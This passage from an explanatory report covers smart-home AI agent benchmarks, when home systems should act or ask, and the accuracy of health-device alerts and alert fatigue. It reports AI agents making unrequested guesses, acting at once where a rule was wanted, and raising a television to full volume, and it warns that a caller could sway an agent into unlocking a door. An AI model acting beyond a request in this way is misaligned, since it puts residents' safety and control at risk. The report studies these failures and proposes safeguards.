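| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
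| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

Claude's errors were mostly unrequested guesses, while DeepSeek's were mostly needless questions. Which kind of error is worse depends on the device, but the benchmark counts errors with a lamp and a lock equally. A household that wanted to prevent wrong actions would prefer GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet on this measure, though Claude made fewer of these errors in total.

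Performance also fell as homes grew. Gemini's success rate with tools dropped from 90 percent in simple homes to 79 percent in complex ones, and GPT-5.4's dropped from 85 to 71 percent. AI companies have since released stronger models, so current agents would probably score higher. They may still do worse in larger homes, which have more devices for an agent to mix up.

Yu and colleagues tried to make agents more dependable with IoTGPT, which breaks a request into smaller tasks, translates each into device commands, and fills in settings from the user's preferences. It then shows the user the whole plan for one review and stores the finished tasks for reuse. Fifteen people, with an average age of 28, compared it with two earlier agents on eight requests. IoTGPT scored 6.0 on a seven-point scale for how well the settings matched the preferences, and the others scored 3.0 and 2.2. The preferences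 came from a record of past behaviour that a language model had invented, so participants were judging how well the agents suited a fictional user, not themselves.

In a second study, the same people set up automations of increasing difficulty. One request was "When I watch TV, I want my house to be like a movie theater." An earlier agent called SAGE often ignored the "when" and acted immediately instead of creating a rule. It failed on every participant's request in the two harder scenarios, while IoTGPT got them all right. One participant was alarmed when the system suddenly raised the television volume to 100.

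IoTGPT still relies on the user to catch unsafe commands at the final review. Yu and colleagues suggest a built-in limit, such as capping the volume at 50. Like the 6-unit cap on Control-IQ's automatic boluses, such a limit works even when the software has misunderstood the situation. Unlike a final review, it also protects people who approve plans without reading them.

Agents do worse when something in the house breaks. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) measured how closely agents' commands matched a reference answer. The best model scored 90 percent on requests involving several devices, but no model scored above 49 percent on 25 cases that included power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life. The figures are uncertain with so few cases, and a response that differs from the reference may still be sensible, but the gap is large.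 When the researchers connected an agent to a live Home Assistant system, they left out all critical devices and gave the agent a temporary access token that a user could revoke at any time.

### Agents that decide whether to step in

All these agents wait for a request. A kitchen assistant that keeps a pot from boiling over has to notice the problem and act in time without being asked. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called ProAgent, described in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*. It receives a standing role, permissions and a list of device capabilities, but nobody tells it which event to expect.

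ProAgent splits the decision between two models. A small, fast model monitors the incoming video and repeatedly decides whether to respond. A larger one determines whom to address and what to say or do. The researchers trained the fast model on 224,268 sequences from 20,258 videos, including periods labelled as times to do nothing.

ProAgent was tested on recorded videos using F1, a score that falls when a system misses moments that need a response or responds at moments that don't. When told what kind of help to give, ProAgent scored 42 percent, compared with 36 percent for the best alternative. With only a general role, it scored 33 percent and the runner-up scored 32, but ProAgent made 0.18 unneeded responses a minute while the runner-up made 7.65. Another system made only 0.05 but scored 1 percent because it hardly ever responded.

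Even 0.18 a minute is about 11 an hour, too many for a household to live with. The rate might be lower in a quiet house, since the test uses videos in which something relevant happens. An F1 of 33 percent means the system still misses many needs or gets the timing wrong.

In 60 staged cases with a small robot, ProAgent's warnings missed the ideal moment by an average of 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 21 seconds for four general-purpose models. In other recorded scenes, the robot approached a person who had slumped onto a sofa and stayed nearby. Moving closer is a sensible response to an uncertain sign of trouble because the robot can move away again. Yang and colleagues caution that a timely response in a video does not show that the response would physically help anyone, and that inferring a need does not give the system permission to act on it.

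### Four decisions in one house

The same house may contain devices with very different consequences, so one level of automation for the whole system would be a mistake.

| Decision | What can be undone | Time available | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a lamp | Everything | Seconds | Act |
| Heat a frail person's home | The setting, but not hours of cold | Usually hours | Act to keep the temperature within a safe range; ask before leaving it |
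| Unlock the front door | The lock, but not what happens while it is open | Usually minutes | Ask |
| Call emergency services | The call, but not a delay in getting help | Minutes | Ask aloud, then call if nobody answers |

Answering a question about a lamp takes about as much attention as using the switch, so asking is almost never worthwhile. The system should act, and anyone who disagrees can turn the lamp off.

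Turning down the heating while a frail person is at home does far more harm than heating an empty house. Suppose that lowering the temperature saves fuel worth 1 if the house is empty and does 100 in harm if the person is there. By the threshold formula, the system should lower it only if it is more than 99 percent sure that the house is empty. Two hours without movement near one wall sensor is far too little evidence for that, since the person may be ill in bed upstairs.

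*From Ideal to Real* (2026), which tests smart homes for safety faults, includes a requirement that the temperature stay within a set range while people are at home or asleep. For a frail person, the minimum temperature should also apply when the system registers the house as empty, unless someone confirms that it is. The system should also be able to alert a relative or carer, because no setting can warm a house whose boiler has failed.

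An agent can lock the doors at night on its own, as long as people inside can always open them by hand. Unlocking a door can let in a burglar within seconds, and a caller with an urgent story could sway an agent just as the email about the house purchase could. The agent should therefore unlock a door only with a resident's permission each time, or under a narrow standing rule, such as unlocking for the fire service when the smoke alarm sounds.

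An emergency call is the hardest case because the person who needs help may be unable to ask for it. Suppose a sensor detects a possible fall, and only 5 percent of such signals are real emergencies. If a justified call does 100 units of good and a false one does 10 units of harm, the system should call only when the probability of an emergency is above about 9 percent, so it should not call straight away.

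A home monitoring system that detects a possible emergency can ask aloud whether the person is all right and wait one minute before deciding whether to call for help. If 95 percent of people who are fine answer, but only 30 percent of those in trouble can, silence is strong evidence of an emergency. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 signals are real. Then 35 people in trouble will not answer, and neither will about 48 of the 950 who are fine. After silence, the probability of an emergency is therefore 35 out of 83, or 42 percent, and the system should call.

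Calling for help when the person doesn't answer reverses the usual rule for approval prompts, in which no answer means no. This makes sense only when silence is more likely in a real emergency than in a false alarm. It would be wrong for front-door prompts, where silence usually means that nobody is looking at the phone. The person must also be able to hear the question, so a system that speaks from the kitchen to someone asleep upstairs will make many false calls.

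### Several people, one system

In a home, automation that responds to one person's movements or requests often changes conditions for everyone else, whereas an insulin pump acts on data from the person who receives the insulin. For example, someone who can't sleep walks past a sensor and turns on a light at a partner's doorway, or one person says "time to sleep" and the agent darkens a room where another is reading. Guests and people receiving care may not have agreed to this automation.

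A more accurate estimate of what the speaker wants doesn't resolve conflicts between people who share a home. Suppose one partner asks for a cooler bedroom, and the agent knows for certain that they want it. Cooling the room benefits that partner by 3 and harms the other by 5. If the agent considers only the partner who spoke, it will cool the room and leave the couple worse off by 2. If it instead adds up everyone's preferences, people who complain more would seem to care more.

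Current agents mostly don't consider whether to act or defer. Yu and colleagues report that IoTGPT can't resolve conflicts even between one person's own preferences. If someone wants a room both cool and quiet, it turns on the noisy air conditioner. *SMH-Bench* includes a request to lock the parents' bedroom door at 10 p.m. and turn on its defence mode. An agent passes if it schedules the right actions, whether or not the parents have agreed.

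Control also tends to end up with one person. In Yang and Newman's study, whoever had chosen and installed the thermostat generally controlled it. One woman, whose husband was the main user, had found their previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of changing the setting. The Nest's phone app made it easy for her to help control the temperature. But such an app also lets someone at work change the temperature for whoever is at home.

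When a home system asks whether to act, it should ask a person the action will affect, or someone who is with them. If it sends a question about lowering the heating to the account holder's phone, he may reply quickly without knowing whether his mother, who is at home, is cold.

Chandra and Navneet (2025) argue in *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, a review of ethical principles for household AI, that people should choose which decisions to delegate and always be able to take them back. This doesn't settle whose choice counts in a shared home. One workable division gives each person control of their own bedroom and lets anyone present change the lights or temperature in shared rooms. Neither rule would apply to the minimum temperature for a frail resident, so nobody could lower it from a phone to save money.

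## How often alerts are right

The fall sensor in the emergency-call example sent 950 false signals for every 50 real ones. Even a well-made detector can have a similar ratio if the event it detects is rare enough.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who get an alert. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who don't get one. Manufacturers usually publish these two figures, but someone who has just received an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all wearers who have the condition:

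(sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose 10,000 people wear a device with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity.

| | 1% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right alerts | 90 | 900 |
| False alerts | 99 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | 91% |

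The device is the same in both columns. At a base rate of 1 percent, it gives false alerts to only 1 percent of healthy people, but there are 9,900 of them. Catching every real case would raise the predictive value only from 48 to 50 percent, while cutting the false alert rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 90 percent. A company that sells to mostly healthy people therefore has a strong reason to keep specificity high, even if its device misses more cases.

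The base rate also limits what an ordinary wearer can learn from published accuracy figures. Barrera, Solorzano and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, pooled 26 studies and found 95 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that raises the risk of stroke. The people in these studies had a median age of 66.5, and about 11 percent had the condition. In such a group, 80 percent of alerts would be right, but if only 1 percent of wearers had the condition, 24 percent would be.

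### Many small chances of error

A glucose sensor that takes 288 readings a day has 288 chances a day to send a false alert. Even if the risk is only 1 in 10,000 per reading (a specificity of 99.99 percent), the wearer gets about ten false alerts a year. If the wearer also has two dangerous lows a year and the device catches both, only about 16 percent of its alerts are right. People tend to respond less to alerts that have often been wrong, so the false alerts could also make the wearer less likely to act on the two real ones.

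A device can reduce false alerts by waiting for a second abnormal reading. But sensor errors tend to last, so the second reading adds much less evidence than it would if errors were independent. Someone who sleeps on a sensor for 20 minutes may cause four false low readings in a row, whereas independent errors would produce two in a row about once in 950 years. Waiting also takes five minutes, during which glucose that is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute drops another 15 mg/dL.

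### The Apple and Fitbit heart studies

A smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes with each pulse of blood. Software can look for the uneven gaps between pulses that atrial fibrillation causes. Doctors need an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to confirm the condition.

For *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (2019), Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues recruited 419,297 Apple Watch users who reported no history of atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52 percent) received an irregular pulse notification. The researchers offered these people a video consultation and mailed them an adhesive ECG patch to wear for up to a week. Of the 450 who returned a patch with usable data, 34 percent had atrial fibrillation.

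The watch kept checking people's pulses while they wore the patch. When it detected another irregular pulse that would have triggered a notification, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same time in 84 percent of cases.

The 84 percent figure measures how often the heart was in atrial fibrillation when the watch flagged it. The 34 percent figure measures how often people who got a notification had an episode during a week of patch monitoring that started an average of 13 days later. Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes, so a later patch can miss it, as Stanford Medicine (2019) points out. A doctor deciding whether to order a patch would want the 34 percent figure, because it predicts how often the patch will find atrial fibrillation.

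The chance that a first notification is right probably lies between 34 and 84 percent. The lower figure leaves out people whose episodes had stopped by the time they wore the patch. The 84 percent is likely too high because it comes from people the watch had already flagged once, about a third of whom had atrial fibrillation that week, a far higher rate than among ordinary wearers. But only about a fifth of the people who received notifications returned usable patches, and they may have differed from the rest.

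The Fitbit Heart Study, which used a similar design, enrolled 455,699 people and notified 1 percent of them of an irregular rhythm, including 0.7 percent of those under 65 and 3.6 percent of those 65 and older (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022, *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices*). A patch applied a median of 19 days later found atrial fibrillation in 32 percent of 1,057 people. When the device flagged an irregular rhythm again while people were wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 221 of 225 people, or 98 percent.

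Doctors in the Fitbit study also excluded 142 people at the first consultation because they already had a diagnosis or were taking drugs to prevent clots. Some of their notifications were probably right too, but the 32 percent doesn't include them.

Other follow-up methods give different results. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* (Abdelrazik, Eldesouky and colleagues, 2025) summarises a Chinese study of Huawei devices in which doctors confirmed atrial fibrillation in 227 of the 262 people they followed up, or 87 percent. Only 0.23 percent of users were notified, so the software may have flagged mainly long or frequent episodes, which are easier to find later.

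### How a threshold trades missed cases for false ones

Apple's software took a one-minute sample of the pulse about every two hours. After an irregular sample, it took one every 15 minutes, and it sent a notification if five out of six were irregular. Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues (2025), in *What’s the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?*, calculate that a single continuous episode would have to last at least an hour and a quarter to trigger a notification. Fitbit's software analysed the pulse continuously while the wearer was still, in overlapping five-minute windows. It sent a notification after 11 irregular windows in a row, or about 30 minutes.

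Requiring more evidence made alerts more accurate. In the Apple study, a single irregular sample coincided with atrial fibrillation 71 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a full notification. Fitbit's alerts, which required an unbroken run of irregular samples, were right 98 percent of the time.

Among people wearing the patch, Fitbit's software had a specificity of 98.4 percent, so it gave few false alerts, but its sensitivity was only 67.6 percent, so it missed about a third of those who had atrial fibrillation that week. It had usable data for a median of eight hours a day, mostly during sleep, and 22 percent of the people with atrial fibrillation had episodes only while awake. It also tended to miss shorter episodes. Each person's longest episode lasted a median of 7 hours among everyone with atrial fibrillation and 11 hours among people the software flagged.

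Nobody knows how many cases Apple's algorithm missed in its study, because people who received no notification didn't get a patch. Johnson and colleagues warn that the absence of a notification may therefore give false reassurance, particularly to people at high risk of stroke, for whom even short episodes can matter.

The two algorithms differed in how much data they used as well as in strictness. Fitbit's used much more per hour, so it could require a longer unbroken run of irregular pulses and still catch a 30-minute episode that Apple's could easily miss. For a given amount of data, reducing false alerts means missing more cases. Collecting more data can reduce both kinds of error, but it drains the battery faster.

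A correct alert may still not lead to useful treatment. Johnson and colleagues estimate that giving a week's ECG to every notified smartwatch user in the world would take 31 million days of recording. The patches in both studies found atrial fibrillation in about a third of notified wearers, compared with 9 to 10 percent when doctors monitor unselected patients for a week and 15 to 24 percent after a stroke. Notified wearers would get priority for monitoring if yield were all that mattered. But many of them are too young to benefit much from clot-preventing drugs, while a stroke patient with the same diagnosis is likely to benefit. The p in the decision rule can therefore be low even when an alert is right.

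### What a blood pressure alert means at different ages

In September 2025, the FDA cleared Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature for adults aged 22 and over who have no diagnosis of high blood pressure and are not pregnant. According to Apple (2025), the watch records one minute of the pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer is still, but doesn't measure blood pressure. A machine-learning model scores each recording for signs of hypertension, and the software averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days. The watch notifies the wearer if the average exceeds a threshold, which Apple chose to keep false alerts rare.

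In the main trial, 1,863 people provided enough data from both the watch and a home blood pressure cuff. Of the 585 with hypertension, 241 received a notification, a sensitivity of 41.2 percent. Of the 1,278 without it, 1,179 received none, a specificity of 92.3 percent. In this group, where nearly a third had hypertension, 71 percent of notifications were right.

Most age groups have a different base rate. Researchers at the universities of Utah and Pennsylvania used a national survey to estimate how many eligible Americans have hypertension without knowing it. They put the figure at 14 percent for adults under 30 and 45 percent for those aged 60 and over, according to University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood* (2026). Applying the cleared sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people in each group gives:

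| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Have undiagnosed hypertension | 140 | 450 |
| Right alerts | 58 | 185 |
| False alerts | 66 | 42 |
| Chance of hypertension after an alert | 47% | 81% |
| Chance of hypertension without an alert | 9% | 34% |

The researchers' own figures are within a percentage point of these. For a 25-year-old, an alert more than triples the chance of hypertension, to slightly below 50%. For a 65-year-old, an alert means hypertension is very likely, but the absence of one does little to rule it out. An older wearer with no alert is still more than twice as likely to have hypertension as the average person under 30. About one in five eligible adults who get no alert have hypertension, according to ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*.

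The feature's accuracy varies with age, which these calculations ignore. In Apple's trial, after adjustment for other differences, sensitivity among people under 60 was 0.69 times that of older people, and specificity was 1.09 times as high. If a third of the trial's participants with hypertension and a fifth of the others were 60 or over, sensitivity would be about 52 percent in the older group and 36 percent in the younger, and specificity would be 86 and 94 percent. The chance of hypertension after an alert would fall from 81 to about 75 percent for the older wearer and stay just under half for the younger one. Without an alert, the older wearer's chance would be about 31 percent. Most of the difference between the age groups would still come from the base rate.

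The trial defined hypertension as an average of at least 130/80 mmHg, and 53 of the 99 people who received a false alert had elevated blood pressure just below that line. Those alerts were less wrong than the others because the risk from blood pressure rises gradually. The feature also detected severe cases more often, catching 54 percent of people with stage 2 hypertension but only 30 percent of those with the milder stage 1.

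The feature repeats its assessment every 30 days, which gives it more chances to be wrong. In a longer study of 187 people without hypertension, about 14 percent received at least one false alert over six periods, compared with 8 percent over the single period in the main trial. If errors had been independent from month to month, about 38 percent would have received one. Most of the false alerts came in the first month, probably because some people's pulse signals consistently resemble those of people with hypertension. If so, a second notification from the same watch would add little evidence.

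A blood pressure cuff adds much more because it measures something else and has different errors. It is also cheap and harmless, so a 47 percent chance of hypertension easily justifies using one, but it doesn't justify starting medication based on the watch alone. Adam Bress, senior author of the Utah and Pennsylvania analysis, recommends a careful cuff measurement in the clinic, and then considering measurements outside it to confirm the diagnosis.

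People who get no alert still need ordinary screening, which US guidelines recommend every year from age 40 and every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. The watch may not have assessed them at all. In PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026), the Japanese regulator's account of the same trial, the feature had too little data to produce a result for 83 of 1,942 people.

### When the reading itself is wrong

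The watches in these studies could misinterpret a correctly recorded pulse signal. A device can also send a false alert because its sensor measured the wrong value. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors were giving readings below the wearer's true glucose. Abbott said that about 3 million sensors from the production line involved were in the United States, and that roughly half had already expired or been used.

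A person who trusts a false low reading may eat sugar they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. Over time, either can lead to dangerously high glucose. As of November 14, 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA. Abbott says 57 of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the United States. By January 7, 2026, reported serious injuries had risen to 860, while deaths were unchanged (FOX 32 Chicago's *FDA* (2026)). The FDA classified the recall as its most serious type (FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*). These reports don't establish that the sensors caused the harm in each case, and some injuries may have gone unreported.

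If a sensor consistently reads 85 mg/dL too low, waiting for another reading doesn't help, just as it didn't with the defibrillators that counted extra beats. A wearer whose true glucose is steady at 150 will keep seeing 65. The same fault also hides dangerously high glucose, because a true level of 260 appears as 175, which is within the target range and triggers no high-glucose alert.

A person can check a low-glucose alert with a fingerstick, which measures glucose in a drop of blood. Suppose 48 percent of these alerts are right, and a fingerstick confirms 95 percent of real lows and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false ones. The chance of a real low then rises to about 95 percent if the fingerstick agrees with the alert and falls to about 5 percent if it disagrees. As with the blood pressure cuff, the second measurement is useful because it doesn't share the first one's fault.

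The wearer has to suspect that a reading is wrong before checking it. Someone who feels well while the screen shows 50 has a reason to check, but a person who no longer feels the symptoms of low glucose lacks that clue, and a sleeping person won't notice anything. Wearers did eventually notice the fault, and Abbott says in a letter to customers that it learned of the problem from their reports of incorrect low readings.

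An insulin pump has no second measurement to check its glucose sensor against. If the sensor reads 65 mg/dL when true glucose is 150, a pump with Control-IQ's thresholds will stop basal insulin and keep it off for as long as the readings stay low. Over eight hours, the example wearer would miss 5.6 units, enough to raise glucose by about 280 mg/dL, to around 430, and risk ketoacidosis.

The pump can check whether the readings are plausible. After two hours without basal insulin, glucose should normally be rising, so a reading that stays at 65 mg/dL suggests a faulty sensor. It could also be a real low after a large bolus or a long run. The pump can't distinguish the two, but the wearer can with a fingerstick, so this is a good time to wake them and ask for one. If nobody responds, a time limit on withholding insulin would reduce the harm from a false low, but it would also restart insulin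 during some real lows.

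## Alert fatigue

Waking a wearer to check a suspicious reading works only if the wearer still responds to alerts. Alert fatigue is a decline in a person's response to alerts caused by receiving many of them, especially false or useless ones. People also use the term loosely for any unanswered alert, but a person can have other reasons for not responding.

Suppose a pump sounds an alert because glucose has reached 200 mg/dL an hour after lunch. A wearer who silences it in a meeting without reading it has ignored it. A wearer who reads it, sees that the pump has already given a correction bolus and decides to wait has overridden it for a good reason. A wearer who used to check every such alert but has had so many that they no longer look has alert fatigue.

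The pump's log shows an alert followed by a button press whether the wearer had alert fatigue, was busy in a meeting, or had decided to wait. Fewer alerts would help the wearer with fatigue, and a vibration that repeats after the meeting would help the busy one, while the wearer who decided to wait needs no help.

### Alerts and automated insulin delivery

For *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults with type 1 diabetes who received care from the University of California, Los Angeles health system. Of the 838 people in the analysis, 244 wore only a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), 79 combined a CGM with an insulin pump that they mostly ran in manual mode, and 515 used automated insulin delivery at least five days a week.

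| | CGM only | CGM and manual pump | AID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get alerts several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% |
| Often or always find them disruptive | 21% | 30% | 32% |
| Often or always ignore them | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Often or always over-correct lows | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Often or always over-correct highs | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| Often or always find them helpful | 54% | 58% | 60% |

Of the 515 AID users, 187 (36 percent) often or always ignore alerts. The paper's text gives 258, but that is the total for all three groups.

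After adjustment for age, gender and years with diabetes, the odds of reporting that they ignored alerts more often were 1.86 times as high for AID users as for CGM-only users (95 percent confidence interval 1.40 to 2.47). Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is in percentages. If 20 percent of CGM-only users ignored alerts more often, for example, an odds ratio of 1.86 would put the figure for AID users at about 32 percent. AID users also had higher odds of reporting frequent alerts (odds ratio 1.98), finding them disruptive (1.67) and over-correcting lows (1.61).

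These answers don't show how often people ignored alerts because of fatigue. An AID user has more reason than a CGM-only user to ignore an alert, because the pump may already be correcting the problem. Everett and colleagues asked how often people ignored alerts, but not whether they used to respond more often.

The opposite mistake, over-correction, was common in every group. Across the whole sample, 32 percent often or always over-corrected lows and another 44 percent sometimes did. For highs, the figures were 18 and 50 percent. Everett and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts make people anxious and prompt them to over-correct, which could make glucose swing between low and high.

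AID could make this worse for lows. By the time a low-glucose alert sounds, the pump may have withheld basal insulin for half an hour, which will eventually leave the example wearer's glucose about 18 mg/dL higher. A snack that would have been the right size without the pump is then too big. The pump responds to the rise with more insulin, which can cause the next low. The survey didn't include glucose records, so nobody knows how often this happens.

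Only 18 percent of the 5,650 people invited responded, and people annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to respond. All respondents came from one health system and reported their own behaviour on an unvalidated questionnaire. The researchers did not check the number of alerts against device logs.

The survey also can't show that automation caused the difference, because the participants had chosen their devices with their doctors. AID users had worn a CGM for an average of 8 years, compared with 5 for CGM-only users, and the analysis didn't adjust for this. Some AID users may ignore alerts more because they have lived with them longer.

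### Why automation can add alerts

A system that prevents high and low glucose should need to warn about it less often. In *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025) review 30 studies of children and their families and note that hybrid closed loops reduce overnight interruptions caused by glucose levels. But automation also adds equipment and new messages about how that equipment is working.

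A CGM sends alerts about glucose, a lost signal, a weak battery or a sensor about to expire. A pump adds alerts for a blocked tube, a problem at the infusion site or a nearly empty reservoir. An AID algorithm may also alert the wearer when it can't calculate a safe dose, has given a correction or is returning control to them.

In a study of 76 young users of an early hybrid closed loop, night alarms divided about evenly among four types. Giza and colleagues list these as glucose levels, sensor upkeep, the pump and the automatic mode. If so, only about a quarter concerned the wearer's glucose level.

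Connected devices also repeat each other's alerts. Everett and colleagues point out that one glucose event can trigger alerts on the pump, a phone and a watch, and the wearer may have to dismiss each one separately. If each device alerts once before a low and again when it occurs, a single low produces six alerts.

### Children, parents and carers

A child's alerts often go to several people, and the one who has to respond may be asleep. In an anonymous survey that Giza and colleagues describe, about a quarter of parents and carers admitted that they did not respond to repeated alarms. In another study, parents woke to only 37 percent of night alarms. Failing to wake is different from alert fatigue, since a parent may sleep through an alarm even after hearing few others.

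Parents who do wake to alerts lose sleep. In a survey of 100 parents, 73 percent said that diabetes technology woke them at night, and over half of those woke at least four times a week. Most still rated the technology's effect on their child as positive. In an interview study, some carers also set alarm clocks because they didn't trust the glucose sensor to wake them.

Many children reportedly switch off their alerts at school because the noise distracts classmates and reminds everyone of the child's diabetes. Giza and colleagues count this embarrassment as part of alarm fatigue, but it can start with the first alert in a quiet classroom. Vibrating alerts would help with this, but reducing the number of alerts might not.

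Some families stop using a continuous glucose monitor (CGM). In one study of people who had given up a CGM, half said it had too many alarms. Across studies, between 12 and 62 percent of young users stopped, but the studies covered different devices and reasons for stopping. The highest figure comes from a one-year study of 26 young people on an early system, in which 62 percent stopped using its automatic mode because of sensor problems, including alarms.

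Estimates of alarm fatigue range from zero in three studies to 60 percent in one study of parents' sleep, largely because researchers measured different things. Removing a sensor is more serious than ignoring some of its alerts, because the person then loses every correct alert it would have sent.

Alerts can still help young people control their glucose. When 47 children and adolescents moved to a version of their sensor with optional alarms, time in range rose and weekly lows fell over 14 days. The study had no comparison group and was too short to show how long the benefit lasts.

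### Overrides in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when they order two drugs that may interact. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, and the software records the choice. The 2020 review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found that doctors in 23 studies overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts of all kinds, and 56 to 96 percent of drug interaction alerts. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) report in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* that override rates above 90 percent are now typical for interaction alerts.

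A high override rate can mean that doctors have stopped reading the alerts or that the alerts are poor, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose two doctors each override 95 percent of 1,000 alerts, of which 50 matter. One reads them all and accepts exactly those 50. The other accepts 50 at random without reading them, and typically misses 47 or 48 of the ones that matter.

Researchers therefore ask experts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. In the same review, the share they approved ranged from 29 to 100 percent overall, and for interaction alerts it ranged from 0 to 95 percent. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary care, experts approved 68 percent of 496 overrides. Many of the others put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage. The researchers sampled the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the typical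 clinician may have done better.

Between 2019 and 2021, doctors at one large teaching hospital overrode 88 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. If that rate held for every override, about 1,100 prescriptions would have needed a change, or about one a day. The hospital couldn't safely have switched the alerts off, even though the doctors were usually right to override them.

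An override doesn't always mean that the doctor disagreed with the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) and that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27 percent). If those reasons are true, doctors intended to follow the alert's advice in 60 percent of the cases the software counted as overrides.

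The reasons doctors give when responding to alerts may not be true. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). One said that nobody had explained how to respond to alerts, so doctors picked an answer that made sense.

The interviews describe three ways that fatigue affects doctors. Sometimes they don't notice an alert because it has become part of the background. Sometimes they recognise it from its title or colour and dismiss it unread, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". And sometimes an alert is so long or unclear that working out what it means wears them out.

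Doctors felt fatigued mainly when an alert took a lot of effort to understand, and often not when they dismissed alerts by habit. Habit is the more obvious danger to patients, though, and some doctors had seen patients miss doses or receive drugs they were allergic to. Response time is therefore hard to interpret, because a doctor may dismiss an alert quickly out of skill or carelessness, or slowly out of care or confusion. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times can't measure fatigue by themselves, and that researchers should also ask clinicians about it.

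The doctors rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They objected to alerts that repeated, didn't apply to the patient or arrived several at a time, and to alerts that competed with pagers, emails and phone calls. They also paid less attention to an alert that went to a whole team, since each doctor could assume someone else would deal with it. The study relied on volunteers' accounts and did not observe them at work, so it can explain how fatigue arises but can't show how common it is.

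Alerts in hospital software are only a partial guide to alerts on wearable devices. A drug alert interrupts a professional who is already at a screen making the relevant decision, while a glucose alert may interrupt someone who is driving. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that even within hospitals, software alerts need separate treatment from bedside monitor alarms, because the signals and the right responses differ. A continuous glucose monitor is more like a bedside monitor, since both measure the patient's body and can have a faulty sensor.

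### Sepsis alerts that staff acted on

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports on SCREEN, a randomised trial of a sepsis alert at five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The software sent an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and a change in mental state.

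The software first ran silently on all the wards. About every two months, another group of wards, in random order, began to receive its alerts. According to the trial protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, alerts went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a physician each had to acknowledge them. The software then guided them through an assessment.

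The analysis covered 60,055 patients. After a statistical model adjusted for differences between wards and over time, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower on wards with active alerts (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 23 percent). But the unadjusted death rates were almost the same, at 3.2 percent with alerts and 3.1 percent without, according to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews.

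There was good reason to adjust the results, because more wards had alerts in the later months of the trial, when the pandemic was filling hospitals. Of the patients with alerts, 11.8 percent had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2 percent of those without. The crude figures can't show whether sicker patients hid a real benefit or an error in the model created a false one, and either could have happened. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for stressing the relative reduction without discussing how small the absolute difference was.

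Staff did respond to the alerts. Nurses and physicians each acknowledged them for more than 70 percent of the patients who triggered one. Doctors gave intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4 percent of these patients, compared with 6.8 percent of similar patients on silent wards. They also ordered a lactate test, a key blood test, for 14.2 percent, compared with 10.3 percent on silent wards.

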